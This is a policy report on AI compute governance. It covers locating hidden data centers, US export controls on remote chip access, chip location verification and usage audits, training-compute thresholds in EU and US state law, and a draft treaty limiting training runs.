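Epoch AI reports that the largest site it has found, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 MW. Housing the unexplained million in one place would take a data center of about that size, which would be very hard to miss. If the chips exist and are running, they are more likely to be spread over many smaller sites.

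### How small a hidden site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. They reason that a 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

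A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single classifier for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this only shows what is possible with public tools. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

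The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centers. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even without concealment, some data centers lack the outdoor equipment that usually identifies them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

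Even a site at the 10,000-chip limit could finish a run above 10^25 FLOP within 90 days. Operators might also pool several smaller sites, which would take longer to find.

### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records might reveal sites too small for satellites to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten are doubtful, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Parshall, who published a study of the American grid in November 2026, is more optimistic and considers when customers use power as well as how much.

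The study examines training spread across many "islands", groups of chips that each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. The smallest island has 16 H100s. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW), and cooling adds about 60%, so the island uses about 26 kW continuously. That is as much as 20 American households use, so an island is unlikely to be hidden in a home.

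An island with its own electricity meter would stand out among businesses because its consumption is steady. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while an island's average is close to its peak. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have an average load above 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a load as steady as an island's. Inspectors could visit the few buildings that match.

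Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

An evader could instead put the island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host would need an average load at least five times the island's to avoid notice, and finds about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip island. Grid data would not show directly which of them had one, so inspectors would have to visit a random selection. If N sites are possible hosts, k of them hide islands and inspectors visit n, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

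1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The evader needs about 131 islands of 16 chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years. Visiting 5,300 of the 235,000 sites in that time gives a 95% chance of finding at least one island. The table shows Parshall's results for other cases. In the last column, small islands can hide behind much larger hosts.

| Size of run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year | 2,048-chip islands needed | Inspections a year | Worst case for inspectors, per year |
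|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 1 | 330 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 1 | 330 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 12 | 77 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one site exposes the scheme. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A program of that size would be enough to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP and above, but might miss one of 10^25 FLOP.

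These numbers rest on the assumption that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. They also leave out islands hidden inside declared data centers and off-grid sites that generate their own power. Parshall tested the precision of electricity meters with data from the Caltech campus, where the meters are better than those on most utility lines. He found no public data from ordinary meters.

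For an international agreement, the most important assumption is that the electricity data are honest. Parshall considers a government looking for private evaders in its own country, but a government hiding its own cluster could falsify the records or keep inspectors away from the site. A verifier can use satellite images without that government's cooperation, but only to find larger sites. The smallest site a verifier can expect to find therefore depends on how much access the inspected country allows.

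### What a perfect count would leave out

Even a complete list of the owner and address of every AI chip in the world would be a poor guide to who was using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using about 1.6 million of them (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). The rest served cloud customers and products such as search.

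National totals have the same weakness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That estimate is far higher than Epoch AI's figure for official Chinese purchases, partly because it includes chips rented abroad through the cloud.

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the capacity running worldwide. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest. Likely uses include smaller developers' language models, systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, image and video generation, and research in biology and robotics. The contract that determines who uses the chips is often secret, even at data centers that Epoch AI has located and measured.

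The list also would not separate training from inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to final training runs. These estimates come from reported figures that no outsider has checked against the chips' activity.

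OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, half of them to serve customers. If it had moved that half to a single training run for 90 days, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the run would have reached 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP without changing any entry in the inventory. That is nearly as much as the unexplained million H100-equivalents could do. On the same assumptions, the 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to their owners could do 4.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about sixteen times as much as the unexplained million.

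## US export controls and computing power rented abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can compute. But for four years the rules mainly covered who could receive the hardware, so a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could lawfully rent them in another country. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this gap, which required regulating who uses a chip as well as who holds it.

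### Performance, destination and buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the chip's performance, the destination country and the company receiving it.

BIS measures a chip's performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the result is the same at 8 bits. In October 2023 BIS set the main control threshold at 4,800.

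Some chips above that threshold can still go to China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. If an exporter meets certain conditions, BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. It still presumes refusal for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

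The control by buyer dates from November 2023. It covers companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as those companies' subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarifies that the subsidiary's location makes no difference. An exporter therefore needs a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, just as it would for a sale in Shanghai.

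### Renting instead of buying

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owners bought 10,000 H100s in 2025 and installed them near Kuala Lumpur. A Chinese developer then rented all of them for 90 days, sent its code and training data over the internet, and downloaded the finished weights. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the chips performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who visited at any point would have found all 10,000 chips where they were installed, still owned by the company that bought them.

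This was legal because BIS did not treat selling computation as an export. The law firm Wiley traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Data centers could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the same chips would have required a license, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

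The US government tried several times to restrict such rentals. An October 2023 executive order imposed identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. BIS also determined that Americans might need a license to help train a model if they knew it would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country, but this did not restrict ordinary commercial training.

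The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It would have limited most countries to a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, over a set period, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes certificates in which some buyers would have promised not to transfer the chips abroad, including by renting out their computing power. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

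The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote use of advanced chips. By August 2026, the administration was also considering its own restrictions. In *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, Wang (2026) expected these to create more compliance work for cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November.

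BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world when the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or an embargoed country. The rule does not require a license for each rental. BIS decides applications case by case. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a license for the change of use.

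Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. The White House used the same ratio of TPP to chips for the AI Diffusion Rule when it equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

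Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot take back chips already abroad, but it can make it hard for their owner to buy more. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements can be contested. The public can comment until 19 January.

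The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The threshold of 12 million TPP limits computing rate, so the total computation it allows depends on how long the customer uses the chips. A customer with just under 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, and about 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. A customer staying below the threshold at one data center would therefore need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about half that time at 8-bit precision.

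A customer could also rent chips in several places. The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as one system. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would have 7,000 in total but would appear to stay within the limit at every site. If it connected the sites to train one model, the rule might count them as linked, but each site's operator could notice this only if it knew about the other sites.

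Early signs suggest the rule is affecting business. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule appeared (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference abroad. Inference would be easier to keep abroad because a company can divide it among small, unconnected sites.

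### Checking where the chips are

The controls still depend on the hardware staying where the exporter sent it, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The chip can be diverted at any of these sales.

Smugglers can prepare for inspectors who visit a data center to check serial numbers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and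 Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

They also suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to a US embassy. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, requests for 60 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The owner could still send a replica or a different chip with a changed serial number, so the staff receiving it would need to be able to recognize a fake.

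Location verification uses the chip itself. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and a "landmark" server at a known place sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server over fiber within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 km of it. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from a server in Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over ordinary fiber, and usually longer because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judged this timing method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export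 controls.

An evader can easily lengthen the delay, which hides where the chip is but cannot make it seem closer to the server. Shortening the delay is harder. If the verifier has based its distance estimates on typical internet connections, a chip with a fast private line may look closer than it is, although its signal cannot travel faster than light. An evader who controls the landmark server can falsify the measurement.

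Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification software for chips would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

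The most thorough assessment so far comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2026 they compared five kinds of method and judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and the signed-reply method passed. CSET rejected mail-in inspections on security grounds, but Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. Neither assessment of mail-in checks is based on a trial against real smugglers.

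CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signed-reply method. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would give enforcers leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and would force smugglers to spend money on evasion. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. He also said that the method has serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up leads.

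A chip can respond only when it is installed and connected to a network, so the method would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. If a chip never responds, BIS has reason to ask why, but the chip could be broken, switched off or in China.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article's claim that tracking is not feasible at scale looks weaker now that Nvidia is building the technology, but its point about customers still holds. All 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would have passed every location check.

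### Knowing the customer

To apply the November rule, a data center operator must find out who its customers are and who owns them. Banks already do this under "know your customer" rules, and chip exporters run similar checks on buyers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough version for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration, owners, directors, data center addresses and intended use, and compare the names with official lists of restricted parties. Software can search corporate records for hidden links, but its results depend on the quality of those records.

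Cloud companies could make the same checks before renting out chips. But a check at the start of a contract does not show how much computing power the customer later uses, and a front company with a plausible business may pass. Exporters are still responsible if they deliberately avoid asking questions. BIS forbids this in its guidance and treats warning signs, such as an order too large for the buyer's business, as a reason to investigate.

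### Auditing how much each customer uses

Avellar and Grunewald published their proposal for "compute provisioning audits" before the November rule, with possible future limits on cloud sales in mind. The audits would establish how much computation a provider has supplied to each customer. The provider would start with its existing billing records and logs of which chips it assigned to whom and when. Some providers also record utilization or power use.

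For each job, the provider calculates the total FLOP from the chips it assigned and the time they were active. A provider that has not measured utilization can infer it from power use or assume a standard value. The provider then adds up the FLOP across each customer's jobs, checks the total against the chip-hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year.

A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days is billed for 2.88 million chip-hours, or about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. If the logged jobs add up to only 2.3 million chip-hours, the auditor has to ask about the other 580,000. The chips may have stood idle for those hours, or the logs may be missing some of the customer's work.

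Suppose that the same customer makes the same arrangement with three providers. Each provider reports about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the customer has used about 1.2 × 10^25 in total. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per customer, every report would look compliant. The providers, or an agency that receives all their reports, would have to combine the figures to find the violation. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a system for sharing information like the one that American banks use to detect fraud. The system would also need good identity checks to recognize one customer behind several company names.

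The November rule limits capacity, which is simpler to calculate. The assignment logs show how many chips a customer had at once, and the provider can add up their TPP without knowing utilization or running time. But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing. A company's line of business is a poor guide, since Alibaba, for example, is an online retailer that also develops language models. Neither the chips' TPP nor a total in FLOP would distinguish recommender systems from language models.

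### Privacy, cost and trust

The audits would give outsiders commercially sensitive information. Avellar and Grunewald call them "relatively invasive" and suggest auditing only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter and are in countries with a high risk of prohibited uses. The auditor also does not need to see a customer's data or code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which providers track only accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings as a customer approaches a legal threshold.

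These replies deal well with the fear that inspectors would read private data or copy models. They are less reassuring about business secrets, because chip-hours show roughly how much a developer spends on computing. If providers shared these figures with each other, competitors would see them. Foreign providers would also be reporting on their customers to the US government, which some of their own governments may oppose.

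The main reply to concerns about cost is that providers already collect the records for billing and fraud detection. Checking the records is a bigger problem, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap in its resources. They propose that approved private auditors do much of the work and that software review the documents, but no system for approving the auditors exists yet. They do not say how much the audits would cost.

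The more basic difficulty is that the provider produces both the logs and the bills. Comparing them can expose mistakes and careless concealment, but a provider that wanted to hide a customer could leave that customer out of both, and the totals would still agree. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely partly on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, and they rate these audits as only moderately effective. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need so little computation that a buyer could use domestic or smuggled chips instead of renting abroad.

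## Laws that set thresholds on training computation

Export controls restrict who can obtain computing power. Other laws let developers train models but impose duties, such as safety tests and reports to the government, when training uses more than a set number of operations. One American measure also set a threshold for computing clusters, making it the clearest legal example of counting both hardware and computation.

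### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report from companies (Federal Register, 2023). The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds applied until the department set others. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

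The second kind of report covered clusters, regardless of what their owners did with them. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. This requirement applied only if the machines were in a single data center and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The two thresholds fit together closely:

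10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 40% utilization, a cluster at the cluster threshold could therefore complete a run at the training threshold in about a month. The cluster reports would show the government who could carry out such a run quickly, and the training reports would show who was carrying one out. Each kind of report covered cases that the other missed. A company using 100,000 H100s to serve customers had to report the cluster but no training run. A company with 10,000 H100s did not have to report its cluster, but it could pass 10^26 operations in about 290 days of training and would then have to report the model.

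Together, the reports also allowed a rough comparison of a company's computing capacity with its declared training. Suppose a company reported a cluster of 200,000 H100s and one 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% utilization, the cluster could have done 6.2 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the run would have used only about a sixth of its capacity. The rest might have gone to customers, experiments or a second large run, and the order did not require the company to account for it.

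Even the size of a reportable cluster was uncertain. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the order did not specify a numerical precision. The threshold was about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits. The 100,000-chip cluster that xAI had in Memphis by July 2024 was therefore either just below the threshold or almost double it.

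President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, instead relies on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. It also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine the most capable models before wider release. Participation is voluntary.

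### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law classes such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider, usually the developer, must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s reach this threshold in about 29 days, the same time that 100,000 H100s take to reach the American order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

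The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to work out a model's total training computation. A developer should estimate the total before the main training run, because by then it has already planned how much computing power to use. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total, including after the model's release.

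The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how it was calculated. Developers may calculate the total from their hardware or from the model's parameters and training tokens. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips.

The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore mean anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so an honest developer could report a figure below the threshold when the true figure is above it. The margin is also fairly hard to meet, since the two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

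These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

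### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law gives no formula for calculating this total and no margin of error.

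Developers of these models must publish safety information and report serious incidents. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with few paying customers could therefore train a very large model and avoid the strictest requirements.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations and defined the developers it covered by how much they spent on computing. In March 2026, lawmakers replaced the spending test with California's revenue figure of $500 million, a change that National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had described in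 advance. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments also align some key definitions with California's and let a new state office write detailed rules. That office could settle questions that the law leaves open about how to calculate training computation.

Both laws face possible federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

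### Which computation counts

A developer does much more computing than the final training run requires. Before that run, researchers test methods on smaller models. Afterward, they usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. They may also train it on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generated.

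The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but with several exceptions:

| Computation | Counts toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main run on a large body of data (pre-training) | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
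| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model to score outputs (a reward model) | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The exceptions can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, the developer of the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, which took 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, might use it to write 4 trillion tokens of training text. This takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12), or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then keeps the best quarter of the text, adds other data, and uses another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

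The smaller model's official total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If the larger model's own training also counted, the total would be 4.0 × 10^25, four times the threshold. If the developer published the practice text, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24, even though its chips would have done the same work.

Experiments widen the gap between the legal total and the computation the chips perform. If the developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to find a better way to train the smaller model, its chip records for the project would show 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, of which less than a third would count toward the legal total. Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments suggests such proportions are realistic. An inspector would have to know what each job was for, as well as how many chip-hours it took.

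Exempting evaluations avoids penalizing developers for testing their models, and exempting failed experiments avoids having to decide which models each one helped improve. The exception for distillation is harder to justify in terms of risk, because the smaller model benefits directly from what the larger one learned.

California's definition covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but leaves unclear whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts. This matters more as developers generate more of their training data. That computation can also be difficult to calculate, because a developer may mix synthetic data from several projects and use only part of each batch.

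A model can also pass through several companies. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of the hypothetical model's 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.03 × 10^25. Another company could therefore add 10^25 FLOP of training, the threshold for a new model, and would not normally take on a provider's duties.

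### Who checks the figure

Developers estimate their own training computation, and governments have no independent way to measure it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing program all rely on developers' own figures. None has a technical method for checking a reported total or confirming that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

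The EU's new powers only partly fill this gap. Testing a finished model can show what it can do, but not how many operations went into training it. The AI Office can demand information and fine a company for refusing. It could ask for chip-hours, utilization logs and the assumptions behind an estimate, but all of this evidence would come from the company itself. The EU's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

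A false estimate could look plausible. If a run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, its developer could report 9 × 10^24 by claiming that utilization was 30%. A regulator who knew the exact number of chips and the dates of the run still couldn't rule this out, because both rates are normal for language-model training. The regulator would need trustworthy utilization records or a method such as RAND's proposal to reconcile chip-hours with declared work.

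Employees may be the most practical check for now, since some of them know what their company ran. The AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers, and California's law protects employees who report certain risks or violations, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. These measures could deter a company from lying about a large project with many staff, but they depend on someone being willing to come forward.

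The figure matters most for developers near a threshold. A company whose runs each use many times 10^25 FLOP gains nothing from understating them by a quarter, because the reported totals would still exceed the threshold.

### Why the same number means less over time

Training computation is becoming a weaker proxy for capability, partly because algorithms keep improving. Parshall assumes that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 50% a year under a treaty. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve after three years what had previously taken 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and in less than six years it would match an earlier run of 10^26 FLOP. Progress without a treaty could be considerably faster.

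Longer reasoning shifts computation from training to inference. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. The extra computation can improve the answer, but it counts toward a training total only if the developer later trains a model on that reasoning.

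The total also gives little information about how a developer divided its computation between a model's size and its data. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used eleven times as many tokens. Only the smaller model is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

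A fixed threshold covers more models as spending on training grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold every 20 months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models can therefore include many ordinary ones, and it can also miss a smaller model that is unusually capable.

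Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

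### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds can defend them without claiming that FLOP measure danger. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" and defends its use on practical grounds. With a single number, most companies can avoid a complicated assessment. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, by an estimate the Commission cites, so university groups and small businesses rarely need to worry about the threshold.

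The EU law also allows for models that its threshold misclassifies. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence and cannot rely on its safety measures. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Executive Order 14110 instead set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

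This is a convincing defense against the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, because a false alarm mostly leads to extra testing and paperwork. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model only after someone notices the danger, and with no notification to prompt an investigation, that may not happen until after the model's release.

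Testing capabilities directly avoids this problem, and the US government has moved toward such testing with Executive Order 14409. But a test can only be run once a model exists, so it cannot replace an estimate made before training begins. A regulator also cannot learn from a test how much computing capacity a developer still has available for another run.

Errors in reported computation matter less when a threshold selects models for scrutiny than when it bans larger training runs. If a developer understates a model's training computation by 30% under the EU law, the Commission may still examine the model on other grounds. Under a treaty that prohibited runs above a certain size, the same error could conceal a violation.

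## A draft treaty that limits both clusters and training runs

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to do so safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries and set up an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to check compliance. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

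Under the draft treaty, governments would count chips to find every cluster that could complete a forbidden run in a practical amount of time, and inspectors would then check what those clusters compute.

### From the factory to the monitored site

The draft's rules on hardware apply to any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher had set the threshold at eight in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), three months before the draft appeared.

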